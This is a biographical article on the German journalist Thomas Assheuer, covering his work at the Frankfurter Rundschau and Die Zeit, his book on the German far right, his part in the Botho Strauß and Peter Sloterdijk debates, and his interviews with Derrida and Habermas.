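# Thomas Assheuer: career as an editor and essayist at Die Zeit

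## Education, the Frankfurter Rundschau and early writing on the far right

Thomas Assheuer, born in 1955, is a German journalist and essayist. He edited culture pages at the Frankfurter Rundschau, a left-liberal daily, then joined the weekly Die Zeit, where he has written mostly about philosophy, politics and film. He is best known for a 1999 article that helped turn a lecture by the philosopher Peter Sloterdijk into a national dispute over genetic engineering. By then he had been writing about the German far right for nearly a decade.

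Assheuer made his career in the Feuilleton, the section of a German newspaper for culture, criticism and intellectual debate. Parisian newspapers around 1800 used the word, French for a small leaf of paper, for the strip at the foot of the page that carried theatre reviews. German papers kept the reviews and added essays in which historians, philosophers and novelists debate subjects such as the Nazi past, religion and the uses of biology. An article in one paper often draws replies in others. In the Historikerstreit of 1986, a dispute over whether Nazi crimes were comparable to Soviet ones, the historian Ernst Nolte published in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung and the philosopher Jürgen Habermas answered him in Die Zeit.

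Die Zeit, published in Hamburg since 1946, divides its cultural coverage among specialists. Hanno Rauterberg, the deputy editor of its arts section, writes mainly about art, architecture and cities, according to the contributor's note in the Salzburg Festival's *Die neuen Grenzen* (2019). Ijoma Mangold ran the literary pages from 2013 to 2018 and then became the paper's cultural-political correspondent, according to the European Review of Books' *Ijoma Mangold*. Assheuer mainly covered philosophy, but also wrote about politics and cinema.

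The section's internal affairs could become news. In 1997 the theatre critic Benjamin Henrichs, who had been at the paper for more than twenty years, handed in his notice over a quarrel with Sigrid Löffler, the new head of the Feuilleton. He apparently expected his colleagues to support him, but the editor-in-chief accepted his resignation. *Löffler gibt den Henrichs ab* (Rohloff 1997), a hostile but very funny satire in the weekly Jungle World, mocked the commentary that followed in the Frankfurter Allgemeine, the taz and the Tagesspiegel, as well as Löffler's predecessors Fritz J. Raddatz, Ulrich Greiner and Arno Widmann. Few newspapers in other countries would treat a theatre critic's resignation from a competitor as a national event. The Feuilleton has since lost some of this standing. In Politik & Kultur's *Machterwerb und Machtmissbrauch*, a self-described "Feuilleton-Junkie" complains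 that it has shrunk in size, quality, breadth and importance.

### The career on record

Few biographical details about Assheuer are on record. KrimDok's *Assheuer, Thomas 1955-*, an entry in the University of Tübingen's criminology catalogue, gives his year of birth and lists literature and philosophy as his subjects of study. It describes him as an editor in the Feuilleton of Die Zeit with a focus on philosophy, current politics and cinema. He is presumably in the catalogue because of his book on right-wing radicals. The entry's only cited biographical source is Wikipedia, so it is weaker evidence than a library record would normally be.

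The Belgrade publisher Fabrika knjiga describes Assheuer as a former editor of the Frankfurter Rundschau's culture section and a current member of Die Zeit's staff in a note to its Serbian translation of his Sloterdijk article. The article ran in Die Zeit on 2 September 1999, but the note mentions a book from 2000, so it must have been written later. A third short profile, from the publisher of Assheuer's *Tragik der Freiheit* (2014), a study of the writer Botho Strauß, also places him in Die Zeit's Feuilleton.

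None of the three sources gives a university, a degree, or a year for either post, but he clearly worked at the Rundschau before Die Zeit. He had probably moved by the time of his September 1999 article, though a byline doesn't prove he was on staff, since German weeklies publish many outside writers. It is unclear which paper employed him when he wrote his first book or when he entered the dispute over Strauß in 1993.

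### *Rechtsradikale in Deutschland*

That first book came out of a change in German party politics. In January 1989 the Republikaner won seats in the Berlin parliament, becoming the first far-right party to sit in a state parliament since the brief successes of the National Democratic Party (NPD) at the end of the 1960s. Lepszy (1989), in *Die Republikaner*, traced the new party to Bavaria, where Franz Handlos and Ekkehard Voigt, two members of parliament who had left the conservative CSU, founded it with the journalist Franz Schönhuber on 27 November 1983. Handlos and Voigt said they had left because of a lack of democracy inside the CSU and its leader Franz Josef Strauß's part in a loan to East Germany.

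*Rechtsradikale in Deutschland: Die alte und die neue Rechte* ("the old and the new Right") is a guide to this scene (Assheuer and Sarkowicz, 1990). Assheuer wrote it with Hans Sarkowicz, who was also born in 1955. C. H. Beck in Munich published it as a pocket-sized paperback of 222 pages, ten of them bibliography. An updated second edition of 257 pages followed in 1992 (Assheuer and Sarkowicz, 1992). Between the two editions, Germany had reunited, mobs had attacked foreigners in the east, and in April 1992 the Republikaner had again done well, this time in Baden-Württemberg. Libraries catalogue the book under the Republikaner, the NPD, the DVU (German People's Union), nationalism, conservatism and the New Right. KrimDok also lists a separate title by Assheuer, *Die Republikaner*, but gives no further detail.

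The New Right is harder to define than the rest of that list because it is not a party. The term covers writers and groups on the German far right who seek influence through ideas and culture and who distance themselves from open neo-Nazism. Similar circles formed in several western European countries from the late 1960s. Their members wanted to give the far right a new intellectual basis and shift public opinion rather than compete in elections. The French version, the Nouvelle Droite around the writer Alain de Benoist, supplied much of the theory. It argued that a political majority lasts only if its ideas already prevail in the culture, so the work on language and values has to come first.

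One result of that work is ethnopluralism. Unlike the old racists, who ranked peoples as higher and lower, ethnopluralists grant that all peoples are of equal worth but argue that each can keep its character only by living apart from the others. They can therefore still demand that foreigners go home while claiming to respect every culture. The political scientist Hans-Gerd Jaschke tied this doctrine to a revival of older German ideas in his contribution to Jaschke, Pfahl-Traughber and colleagues (1992), an issue of the journal Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte. At the time, Jaschke worked at the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt, where the Frankfurt School began Critical Theory, the tradition of social philosophy that Habermas continued.

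The older ideas are those of the Conservative Revolution, a label for anti-liberal German thinkers of the 1920s and early 1930s on whom the New Right draws. The name reflects their belief that liberalism, parliaments and the market had left nothing worth conserving, so a conservative first had to overthrow the existing order and create something that deserved to last. Carl Schmitt, a jurist, held that politics rests on the distinction between friend and enemy and that the sovereign is whoever decides in an emergency. Ernst Jünger drew from the trenches of the First World War an ideal of the hardened, mobilised man. Arthur Moeller van den Bruck wrote a book called *Das dritte Reich* in 1923, and the sociologist Hans Freyer hoped for a "revolution from the right". These men were useful to later admirers, who could present their anti-democratic tradition as something other than National Socialism,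 although the separation is not very clean, since Schmitt joined the Nazi party in 1933.

Assheuer and Sarkowicz started their analysis from these Weimar authors, according to Rudolf Kroboth's review of the first edition in an Austrian history journal (*Neue Literatur zum Nationalsozialismus*, 1992). Kroboth describes two strands in the book. One is a history of far-right parties and organisations from 1945 to the Republikaner. The other analyses the far right's worldview and traces each element to its origin: the Conservative Revolution, the Nouvelle Droite, new nationalist and social Darwinist accounts of nation and state, and the use of sociobiology (the study of social behaviour as a product of evolution) to argue against the idea that the same norms apply to everyone.

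Kroboth does not report a definition that separates the old Right from the new. The distinction seems to be between organisations and ideas more than between earlier and later dates. The Republikaner were younger than much of the New Right's theory, yet Kroboth's summary places them in the history of parties. If the authors meant this, they were claiming that election results alone would show a reader only half of the subject.

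Kroboth called the book an excellent overview, very informative and concisely written. His one objection concerned the material on Gerd-Klaus Kaltenbrunner, a conservative essayist who favoured rule by elites and a society ordered by estates, and who was therefore sceptical of democracy. Kroboth accepted that there is a grey area between right-wing conservatism and right-wing radicalism, but asked whether the book drew the necessary distinctions within it.

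The same ideas appear in respectable and extremist writing, and sharing Carl Schmitt's suspicion of equality does not make a person an enemy of the constitution. But the New Right's strategy depends on this overlap. Its authors want conservatives to adopt their terms, so an analyst who stopped at the edge of the respectable would miss how ideas pass between the two groups. Judging a given case would require evidence of whether the writer criticises democracy's habits or wants to abolish it. Scholars continued to study this boundary. Wolfgang Gessenharter's article in the issue of *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte* by Betz, Lenk and colleagues (1998) uses separate names for the "intellectual New Right" and the "new radical Right".

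### Botho Strauß and the "Einschnitt" of 1993

Botho Strauß soon became the most famous figure in the grey area. Born in Naumburg in 1944, he was one of the leading German playwrights of his generation. He had edited the magazine Theater heute, worked as a dramaturge at the Schaubühne in Berlin and received the Georg Büchner Award in 1989, according to Rowohlt Theater Verlag's *Botho Strauß*. On 8 February 1993 the news magazine Der Spiegel printed his essay "Anschwellender Bocksgesang" ("swelling goat song"). "Goat song" is the literal meaning of the Greek word for tragedy.

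In the essay, Strauß attacks the culture of a liberal, televised, permanently enlightened society. To be on the right with one's whole being, he wrote, is to experience "the superior force of a memory" that seizes the human being more than the citizen. He called this a revolt against the total rule of the present, which would strip people of myth and of any past that reason has not yet processed. He also borrowed from René Girard, the French theorist of sacrifice and scapegoats, the idea that racism and hatred of foreigners are "fallen" cult passions that once had a sacred meaning and held communities together.

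The timing made that last idea explosive. Mobs had attacked asylum seekers and foreign workers in Hoyerswerda in 1991 and in Rostock-Lichtenhagen in 1992, and in November 1992 arsonists in Mölln had killed three people of Turkish origin. The literary scholar Philipp Theisohn, who was finishing school at the time, remembers these images as the setting in which people read Strauß. (He adds the dead of Solingen, but that attack came in May 1993, more than three months after the essay.)

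Assheuer called the essay an "Einschnitt", a cut or break, in German post-war history. Others were as alarmed. Peter Glotz, a Social Democratic politician and writer, told his friends to note the date because things were getting serious. The taz made the charge of fascism in a rhetorical question. Peter von Becker published a "farewell to Botho Strauß" in Theater heute, Strauß's former magazine, which also carried an exchange of letters headed "Confessions of an unpolitical man?", after Thomas Mann's 1918 book defending imperial Germany against democracy.

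In *Denken nach Botho Strauß*, Theisohn quotes Assheuer's word but not the reasoning behind it. Assheuer's book with Sarkowicz on the far right suggests what that reasoning may have been. It described people who hoped to change the culture before they changed the government, and whose natural outlets were small journals and reading circles. Now Strauß, a celebrated author whose audience had thought of him as its own, was defending counter-enlightenment and myth in the country's most prominent news magazine. On this reading, little in the doctrine was new, and the break was in who was speaking and where. Some on the Right saw the same opportunity and adopted the essay as the founding text of the Conservative Revolution they hoped for.

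Theisohn sets out in some detail the debate over whether Strauß belonged in their company. Strauß volunteered a definition of being on the right, so he can hardly complain when readers see him that way. His defenders reply that the definition concerns memory and art, not politics in the narrow sense. But it becomes political because Strauß denies that a democratic society can supply its own foundations, and that denial can easily lead to justifying decisions by sheer will or by loyalty to the tribe. Yet the essay also expressly rejects ethnic nationalism, speaks of a guilt for the Nazi crimes that exceeds human measure, and names hatred of foreigners and antisemitism as problems. Strauß explains these problems by arguing that a people without myth has no tragedy, and without tragedy no catharsis, so that guilt becomes something one washes off. He thinks the Germans are ready for any outrage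 and just as ready to be indignantly sorry afterwards.

Strauß therefore offered a diagnosis but no programme, which counts against the charge of fascism. It counts much less against Assheuer's word "Einschnitt", which describes an event in public debate, because the essay could be such an event whatever Strauß wanted.

Writing three decades later, Theisohn criticises both camps in a chapter of his book that the literary magazine Volltext (2024) printed in advance. He describes an essay caught in the "fury of the moment", and counts Assheuer's "Einschnitt" as part of that fury. He argues that the commentary stayed outside Strauß's thinking, and the applause from the Right even further outside it. He calls the affair a series of show fights in an arena from which Strauß himself was absent, and admits that he would probably have joined in the outrage had he followed it.

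Theisohn objects that Strauß's body of work, which is far more difficult than the scandal, came to be read through one essay, "Anschwellender Bocksgesang". He does not think the critics misread the essay, which he finds easy to understand and for that reason not very interesting. He regards it mainly as a piece of theatre, with the readers and writers of the Feuilleton as the chorus. He had already found the ideas he values in it, above all the poet's task of reconnecting with a long, unmoving time, in Strauß's afterword to the 1990 German edition of George Steiner's *Real Presences*. There Strauß called for a revolt against a "secondary world" of commentary that has buried the works it comments on.

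The afterword supports reading "Einschnitt" as a judgement about the public. If Strauß had set out the central thoughts by 1990 without a national quarrel, the differences in February 1993 were the outlet, the mention of racism and the background of burning houses. Theisohn's criticism is fair in one respect, because a reader learns nothing about the plays from a single word about a historical break. Assheuer returned to the plays two decades later, in his 2014 study.

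## The 1999 dispute with Peter Sloterdijk over genetic engineering

Six years after Strauß's essay, Assheuer helped to start a larger quarrel of the same kind. Peter Sloterdijk taught philosophy in Karlsruhe and had been well known since his bestseller *Kritik der zynischen Vernunft* (1983). In July 1999 he gave a lecture that touched on the breeding of human beings, and by September it dominated the German papers' coverage of philosophy. Thies (1999), in *Die Sloterdijk-Debatte*, placed the affair in a line with the Historikerstreit, the Strauß debate and the 1998 dispute over a speech by the novelist Martin Walser. Each time, one side said that a single text had broken taboos and half-rehabilitated fascist ideas, and the other complained that the text had been unfairly abridged.

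### The Elmau lecture

On 17 July, Sloterdijk gave a lecture titled "Regeln für den Menschenpark" ("Rules for the Human Park") at a conference on philosophy after Martin Heidegger, held at Schloss Elmau, a castle in Upper Bavaria. He had read the same text in Basel some years earlier, apparently without controversy. He presented it as a reply to Heidegger's *Letter on Humanism* of 1947. Heidegger, who had lost his right to teach because of his Nazi party membership, wrote that letter to the French philosopher Jean Beaufret, who had asked how the word "humanism" could regain a meaning. Heidegger answered that humanists had always been too quick to define the human being as a rational animal, and so had missed the openness to Being that he thought distinguished humans from animals.

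In the Vienna master's thesis *Der Weg zur liberalen Eugenik*, Holzleithner (2025) sets out Sloterdijk's argument in detail. The argument begins with the writer Jean Paul's remark that books are thick letters to friends. On this view, humanism is the circle of friends that such letters create among people who never meet. In antiquity the circle was a small "sect" of the literate. The nation states of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries widened it by making the young read the same classics, much as they made young men do military service.

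Sloterdijk thought the purpose of humanism had always been to tame people. Roman humanists hoped that quiet reading would prove stronger than the spectacle of killing in the amphitheatre. After 1945 that hope was gone. Radio and television had replaced literature in holding mass society together, and violent entertainment had brought back the arena. He therefore asked what still tames people when humanism fails to.

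Sloterdijk found no help in Heidegger, who described the human being as a "shepherd" who guards Being and waits. So he told a story that Heidegger had refused to tell, about how an animal became human by settling in houses and domesticating itself along with other animals. For this he drew on Nietzsche's *Also sprach Zarathustra*, in which the prophet notices that the houses have grown small and concludes that virtue has made the wolf into a dog and man into man's own best pet. Nietzsche blamed priests and teachers, who he thought bred people small while claiming only to educate them. From this Sloterdijk predicted a struggle between "Humanisten und Superhumanisten", friends of man and friends of the overman. He called Nietzsche's fantasy a kind of hysteria, but he kept the idea that taming and breeding are hard to separate.

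The lecture introduced the word "anthropotechnics" for the techniques by which people shape other people. Roney and Rossi (2021) trace Sloterdijk's first use of the word to this text and describe a later, much wider meaning that includes ascetic practice and the ways people protect themselves. In 1999, genetics made the word alarming. Sloterdijk argued that people had been able to leave their biological make-up to God or nature, but that new techniques would force them to take an active part. He thought simply refusing would achieve nothing and that they would have to draw up a code of anthropotechnics ("einen Codex der Anthropotechniken").

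Most of the controversy came from one sentence, in which Sloterdijk asked whether long-term development would lead to a genetic reform of the species, whether people would come to plan traits explicitly, and whether humanity could move from "Geburtenfatalismus" (taking children as they come) to optional birth and "prenatal selection". He called the horizon that these questions opened blurred and "nicht geheuer", roughly "uncanny" or "not quite safe".

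He then turned to Plato's *Statesman*, a dialogue that compares ruling with herding and then with weaving. The good statesman weaves brave and prudent temperaments into one fabric, after combing out unsuitable natures. Sloterdijk read the dialogue as a working conversation among breeders. Rorty, who translated the lecture into English, describes a shift in that reading from rules by which free people would govern themselves to a "codex of compliance". But the lecture ends without a philosopher-king in power. Sloterdijk said that the gods and the sages have withdrawn, leaving books that people seldom open.

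### "Das Zarathustra-Projekt"

Over the summer, the Süddeutsche Zeitung and the Frankfurter Rundschau, Assheuer's former paper, reported that something monstrous had happened at Elmau, without saying exactly what. Assheuer's article of 2 September was far more specific. According to its subtitle, Sloterdijk was demanding a genetic revision of humanity. Assheuer quoted the lecture at length, so he must have had a copy, but his readers could not check his account against the text until Sloterdijk published it on 10 September.

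The Serbian translation from Fabrika knjiga contains the whole argument. Assheuer opens by complaining that philosophers know nothing of natural science and have stopped trying to interpret the world as a whole, while biologists and astrophysicists supply a picture of humanity that the public reveres. He also hints that so few academics had spoken up about Elmau because Sloterdijk was the closest adviser of Siegfried Unseld, head of the publisher Suhrkamp, where philosophers like to publish. Holzleithner thinks Assheuer praised Sloterdijk's wish to reconcile philosophy and science, but in context the praise reads more like sarcasm.

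Assheuer's main charge is that Sloterdijk wants a "demokratiefreie Arbeitsgemeinschaft", a democracy-free working group, of true philosophers and suitable genetic engineers. The group would stop discussing moral questions and take practical measures to revise the history of the species by selection and breeding. To support this charge, Assheuer reconstructs the lecture as a deduction. In his reconstruction, humanism has failed and has left people both harmless and savage, while Heidegger's shepherd is useless in an age that calls for decisions. Genetic technology therefore has to take over from education, and philosophers must supervise it because so grave a matter may not be left to chance or to the geneticists alone.

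On Assheuer's reading, Plato shows how to turn genetic technology into politics. Assheuer argues that Sloterdijk is describing a future he finds attractive while appearing only to report what Plato wrote. In this future, the guardians differ so deeply from the people in their care that elections make no sense, and only those with insight may rule. Assheuer notes that what the new overman would look like remains unclear. He lists the move to optional birth and prenatal selection as the first measure under consideration.

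Sloterdijk had already answered his early critics in the Frankfurter Rundschau, saying that he had only paraphrased Heidegger. Assheuer replied by citing a collection of essays on the future that Sloterdijk had edited for Suhrkamp, which Assheuer dates to 1991. In it, Sloterdijk recommended giving up the inherited "old European" view of the world and welcomed a "biologism" that aimed at an intelligent humanity as a whole. He explicitly ruled out neurobiological apartheid and the class rule of clever mutants over today's human beings. But he added that the worst was possible, though never worse than what happens when more intelligent and nobler people make no selection. Assheuer took this as proof that the Elmau lecture was not a slip by a philosopher who had got lost in Heidegger.

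He did not think Sloterdijk was dreaming, either. He saw in the fantasies a frightening realism about what genetic research might do, and pointed to hopes that scientists had voiced soon after the discovery of the structure of DNA. In 1962 the biologist Julian Huxley proposed eugenic selection to improve the quality of the world's population. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in molecular biology, told a congress of the Ciba Foundation that interventions before birth could regulate the size of the human brain. Assheuer also has Francis Crick, who helped to discover that structure, imagining a radiation-proof creature for space travel, with grasping feet and an ape-like pelvis. (That picture is usually credited to another British biologist, J. B. S. Haldane.)

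Up to this point the article mainly attacks Sloterdijk, but its main philosophical concern is equality. Assheuer argues that genetic technology has destroyed the belief in a timeless human essence, and he does not ask for that belief back. He fears for the moral relation between people, the basic symmetry of those who are free and equal. He makes this point briefly. A fuller version of the argument would be that parents who educate a child try to persuade someone who can later answer back, whereas a designer who fixes a child's traits before birth makes a decision about the child that the child can never make about the designer. Assheuer cites the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who explained the dread of genetic engineering as a fear of losing responsibility itself, the knowledge of good and evil.

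The article ends with politics. Sloterdijk offers the frightening sciences a peace treaty and acts as their "Bewährungshelfer", or probation officer, and in return philosophy becomes the queen of the sciences again. Assheuer connects this with the hostility to monotheism in *Sphären*, the large work Sloterdijk was then writing. He argues that once people forget they are equal as images of God, injustice stops being a scandal, and that fantasies of selection have replaced hopes for justice. If society can no longer be changed, people are expected to adapt to it, and they bring their own bodies to market as capital. He adds that Heidegger would have recoiled from the whole project.

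This last argument depends little on Sloterdijk, since it would apply equally to a liberal market in genetic improvements that no philosopher directed. It is the part of the article that has held up best.

### The open letters and Habermas's answer

Die Zeit printed two open letters from Sloterdijk on 9 September, one to Assheuer and one to Habermas. In the letter to Assheuer, he distinguished "legitimate" improvements through genetic medicine for individuals from "illegitimate" biopolitics for groups. Bogner (1999), in *Pflanzt euch höher* in Jungle World, replied that moral philosophers such as Peter Singer and Richard Hare taught the same thing, and that the liberal press regularly applauded bioethicists for it. Bogner thought the Feuilleton objected to Sloterdijk's Nietzschean vocabulary and would have ignored the same proposal if it had been called "procreative autonomy".

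The letter to Habermas was much angrier. Sloterdijk accused him of secretly directing the controversy. According to *Flirting with fascism*, Andrew Fisher's report in Radical Philosophy, Sloterdijk wrote that Habermas had talked about him with many people but never with him, and had sent copies of the lecture to former students in the press with instructions on how to misread it. Habermas's discourse theory ties the validity of a norm to what the people affected could accept in open argument, so a secret campaign would contradict his own premises.

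From this Sloterdijk drew his most famous line of the affair: "Critical theory is, on this Second of September, dead." He compared it to a sullen old woman who had long been bedridden. September 2 was the date of Assheuer's article, which Sloterdijk was treating as marking the end of the Frankfurt School. According to Antroposmoderno's *Escritores ante el III milenio (V)*, Sloterdijk also told Habermas that the age of the hypermoral sons of National Socialist fathers was coming to an end.

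Die Zeit published a letter from Habermas, quoted by Thies, on 16 September, one week after Sloterdijk's. Radical Philosophy wrongly reported that Habermas had published nothing on the affair. In the letter, Habermas took up the jibe about hypermorality and traced it to Arnold Gehlen, a conservative social theorist who had made the same charge against West German intellectuals. He wrote that even Gehlen, embittered in his later years, would have hesitated to join in again with the fanfare of the "trembling rotten bones", an allusion to a Nazi marching song. Thies had little patience with Sloterdijk's text, but he thought this remark was intolerable and poisoned public debate.

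Habermas appears to have written letters and made telephone calls criticising the lecture, and Assheuer's language is close to his. Habermas had already published three articles on human cloning, and he later made the symmetry between persons a central theme of *Die Zukunft der menschlichen Natur*, his book on genetic engineering. None of this shows that he directed Assheuer's attack. Assheuer specialised in philosophy and had written a book about the far right, so he had his own reasons to be alarmed by a lecture on breeding and selection.

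### The other replies

Ernst Tugendhat, a philosopher who had worked on ethics and language for decades, called Sloterdijk's complaints about a conspiracy rubbish and asked what things had come to if a critic first needed the author's consent. He also asked why Sloterdijk had used the word "Selektion", which involuntarily reminded him of the platform at Auschwitz. More usefully, he divided the question into steps, which Holzleithner reproduces. One could ban all genetic changes to living things, ban only changes to human beings, permit changes that remove hereditary disease, or permit the improvement of any trait. Tugendhat expected most people to stop at the third. The fourth raises the questions of who decides what counts as an improvement and whether we may treat our descendants as our artefacts.

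Tugendhat found no answer to these questions in the lecture. He also rejected its premise, arguing that moral norms are cultural, not genetic, so people could not be bred to be good. His verdict that Sloterdijk had nothing to offer is awkward for Assheuer, because a text so lacking in criteria can hardly be a programme, though it may still make one sound respectable.

In Die Zeit on 23 September, Manfred Frank, who was no admirer of Habermas, dismissed Sloterdijk's performance as a pointless flirtation with embarrassing material. He argued that it suited Sloterdijk that Nietzsche and Heidegger both brushed aside moral scruples, Nietzsche by appealing to physiological compulsion and Heidegger by appealing to what Being sends. A week later, the philosopher Martin Seel added that anyone who takes refuge in literature when a text gets into trouble has talked himself out of philosophy.

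Dworkin's reply, in the issue of 16 September, defended genetic engineering. He was unpersuaded by the charge of playing God, arguing that earlier technologies had also unsettled people and that ethical thinking had developed along with them. He expected society to find egalitarian remedies, perhaps with public grants to help poorer parents choose. Radical Philosophy called this right-wing, which is an odd description of a proposal to subsidise the poor, but it reasonably objected that in a world full of commercial interests such choices might be narrow and sold as freedom. Two weeks earlier, Assheuer had cited Dworkin as evidence of the fear of genetic engineering, but the reply made clear that Dworkin explained this fear and did not share it.

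The Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek wrote in the Süddeutsche Zeitung on 23 September, using the example of *Gattaca*, a film about a society that ranks people by their genes. He thought Sloterdijk's proposal would reproduce existing inequalities in a stricter form, regardless of any egalitarian purpose claimed for it. He also held that some freedom depends on a person's body being partly opaque to them, and that someone who knew every feature of their body as the product of a choice would lose that freedom.

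Essbach (2017), in a speech in Sloterdijk's honour, put the number of contributions to the dispute at over a thousand. The Frankfurter Allgemeine ran an article every day for a time, and on 27 September Der Spiegel printed *Zucht und deutsche Ordnung* (Evers, Franke and Grolle, 1999), a ten-page article on what it called a very German intellectuals' quarrel.

Very few contributions to the debate dealt with laboratories. Tolmein (1999), in *Patentierte Trips und andere Manipulationen*, also in Jungle World, pointed out that prenatal selection was already everyday practice in industrial countries. On 1 September, the day before Assheuer's article, a new European Patent Office rule had opened the way to patents on genetically modified plants and animals. Tolmein thought the philosophers were arguing about a distant future while companies and ministries were deciding what happened in the present.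 This criticism applies only partly to Assheuer. He discussed what scientists had hoped for and what a market in bodies might become, but his evidence about the science was nearly forty years old, and he did not discuss the law.

### Did Sloterdijk recommend selection?

One objection to Assheuer's article is that it presents prenatal selection as a first measure, although Sloterdijk raised it in sentences that begin with "whether" and called them questions. In a defence of Sloterdijk reported by Holzleithner, the journalist Gregor Dotzauer insisted that Sloterdijk had not "demanded" a genetic revision of humanity, an almost word-for-word denial of Assheuer's subtitle. Dotzauer took the lecture as a request for thought, and added that prenatal diagnosis gave parents a freedom of decision that earlier generations had lacked. He accused Assheuer and Reinhard Mohr, who had written of a fascist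 horror vision in Der Spiegel, of attacking Sloterdijk personally and ignoring his arguments.

Assheuer comes close to calling Sloterdijk a fascist in places but never does so. When Sloterdijk speaks of gloomy years after 1945, for example, Assheuer inserts an exclamation mark, as if the years before had been brighter. Thies, like many of Sloterdijk's defenders, treats Assheuer's and Mohr's articles alike as accusations of fascist thinking. *Sobre as regras para o parque humano*, a Brazilian study, attributes the uproar less to fear of genetics than to a loosening of the strict rules by which Germans had interpreted their post-war history. That explanation fits Mohr and Habermas better than Assheuer, who spent most of his article on genetics and equality.

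Defenders also complained that critics had seized on a few remarks about genetics and ignored the rest of a lecture about reading, media and Heidegger. Assheuer did discuss Heidegger and the failure of humanism, but he left out the ending, in which Sloterdijk says that the sages have gone. A speaker who wanted to put sages in charge of human reproduction would be unlikely to end that way. The *Statesman* passages are harder to judge, because Sloterdijk rarely marks where Plato's views stop and his own begin. Holzleithner, writing 26 years later, also blurs the two. He has Sloterdijk "demand" that the statesman comb out unsuitable natures, and a page later says that Sloterdijk offers no alternative to humanism.

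Still, Sloterdijk did more than ask questions. He told his audience that merely refusing would be sterile and that people should take up the game actively, and he wanted a code for playing it. A code can forbid as well as permit, and in his letter of 9 September he wanted it to forbid biopolitics for groups, but he wrote that letter while he was being attacked. The older passage is the best evidence Assheuer had. Its claim that the worst outcome of selection by the intelligent and noble is no worse than having no such selection amounts to recommending it, at least as the lesser evil. But the passage also rejects rule by a genetic elite, so it supports the charge about selection and weakens the charge about democracy.

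Assheuer was therefore right that Sloterdijk had long been sympathetic to selection and had set no moral limits to it in the lecture. But Assheuer himself constructed the democracy-free committee of philosophers and geneticists from Plato, the code and the word "selection", and that committee was what readers remembered. The polemical volume *sloterdijk* (Weber, Rehmann and colleagues, 2022), from the left-wing publisher Argument, still has a chapter on elite breeding with "Das Zarathustra-Projekt Peter Sloterdijks" in its title.

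## Books, interviews and essays since 2000

In 2000 Assheuer and Werner A. Perger, a political journalist at Die Zeit, edited *Was wird aus der Demokratie?* ("What will become of democracy?"). The subject followed from his charge that Sloterdijk wanted to settle the future of the species without asking voters. The same year, the online journal Culture Machine published *Intellectual Courage* (Derrida and Assheuer, 2000), an English translation of his interview with the French philosopher Jacques Derrida. The interview must be older than the translation, because Assheuer opens by treating the 1997 elections in Britain and France, which the left won, as recent.

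Assheuer asked Derrida whether intellectuals could take courage again after years in which they had "seemed paralysed by a posthistorical or cynical attitude". He used "posthistorical" to mean the belief that the great political alternatives are exhausted. Derrida replied that nothing confirmed that intellectuals had lost their courage, and that they had been busy coming to terms with very rapid changes in the public space. Eleven years after those elections, Assheuer asked Habermas a similar question about political alternatives and got a much longer answer.

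### Habermas on the financial crisis

Die Zeit printed Assheuer's interview with Habermas on 6 November 2008, seven weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed and two days after Barack Obama's election. Assheuer and Habermas had spoken before the vote, and Habermas predicted that the crisis would lead Americans to elect their first black president.

In *Luego de la bancarrota*, the Spanish translation of the interview, Habermas (2008) said he was most worried by the injustice of making the weakest groups bear the burden of the financial system's failure. Shareholders would lose money, but these groups would suffer in their daily lives. He thought it hypocritical to blame speculators, who had stayed within the law and followed the accepted logic of maximising profit. He held politicians responsible for the common good and thought they made themselves ridiculous when they moralised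 instead of legislating.

Habermas had just been lecturing at Yale and had watched the crisis on American television. He described rows of abandoned houses in Florida, busloads of buyers from Europe and Latin America, and estate agents showing them closets that the former owners had smashed in rage. Joris reprints this passage in English in *Habermas on the Economic Crisis*, along with Habermas's hope that people would now scrutinise the whole programme of "subordinating the lifeworld to the imperatives of the market". Habermas uses "lifeworld" to mean the everyday relations that people sustain by talking to one another, as opposed to those that run on money or administrative power.

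Assheuer then made a one-sentence case for privatisation, arguing that state bureaucracies cannot run things profitably. Habermas did not dispute this, but answered that some parts of life, such as pensions, are too vulnerable to expose to the stock market. He also counted undistorted political communication as a public good that a democracy cannot leave to investors seeking profit, because purely commercial television will not give citizens the information they need. This is a good argument about broadcasting, but it does not settle how inefficient a public service can be before its users would be better off with a private one. His list of what America had privatised or meant to privatise, from prisons and military security to pensions, also describes plans more than completed privatisations. George W. Bush's 2005 plan to put part of Social Security into private accounts never passed Congress.

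Assheuer's most pointed question was whether this was a legitimation crisis of the kind Habermas had described in a 1973 book. The book argued that governments in advanced capitalist countries take responsibility for the economy and therefore lose public support when it fails. Habermas replied that since 1989 nobody could break out of the world of capitalism, and that one could only civilise it from within. Even in 1973, he said, he had written of legitimation problems *in* capitalism, because most of the western European left had long since stopped regarding the Soviet Union as an alternative.

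Habermas mentioned the calls to cap managers' pay as a symptom of the current problem. Assheuer dismissed these as window dressing before the next year's German election. Habermas agreed, and said they also helped distract people from the failure of politicians who had long known that financial markets needed regulation. He had just reread an article of February 2007 in which Helmut Schmidt, the former chancellor, called for supervision of the "new big speculators".

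Assheuer suggested to Habermas that the end of the communist threat had removed restraints on Western capitalism. Habermas put the turning point earlier. In his account, the managed capitalism of the post-war decades depended on national governments steering their own economies, and it began to fail in the 1970s, when fixed exchange rates ended and the oil crisis struck. Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher then turned the free-market doctrine of the Chicago school into policy, and Bill Clinton and New Labour continued it. The Soviet collapse added triumphalism, and the economic doctrine grew into a view of life as a whole.

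Assheuer also raised the idea that wealth trickles down from the rich to the poor. Habermas thought the evidence had refuted it long ago and said that zones of poverty were growing everywhere. Evidence on inequality within many countries supported him, but the share of the world's people in extreme poverty had roughly halved since 1990, largely because of growth in China.

In one exchange, Assheuer remarked that a surprising number of influential intellectuals had supported Bush. Habermas replied that many of them had learned nothing and named Robert Kagan, an American foreign policy writer who, he said, had responded to the disaster in Iraq by thinking even more plainly in Carl Schmitt's wolfish categories. Habermas also saw a social Darwinist streak in market fundamentalism and thought that it had shaped foreign as well as social policy since 2002. Assheuer's first book, a 1990 work with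 Sarkowicz, had traced both Schmitt's influence and social Darwinism through the German far right, and Habermas now saw them in Washington.

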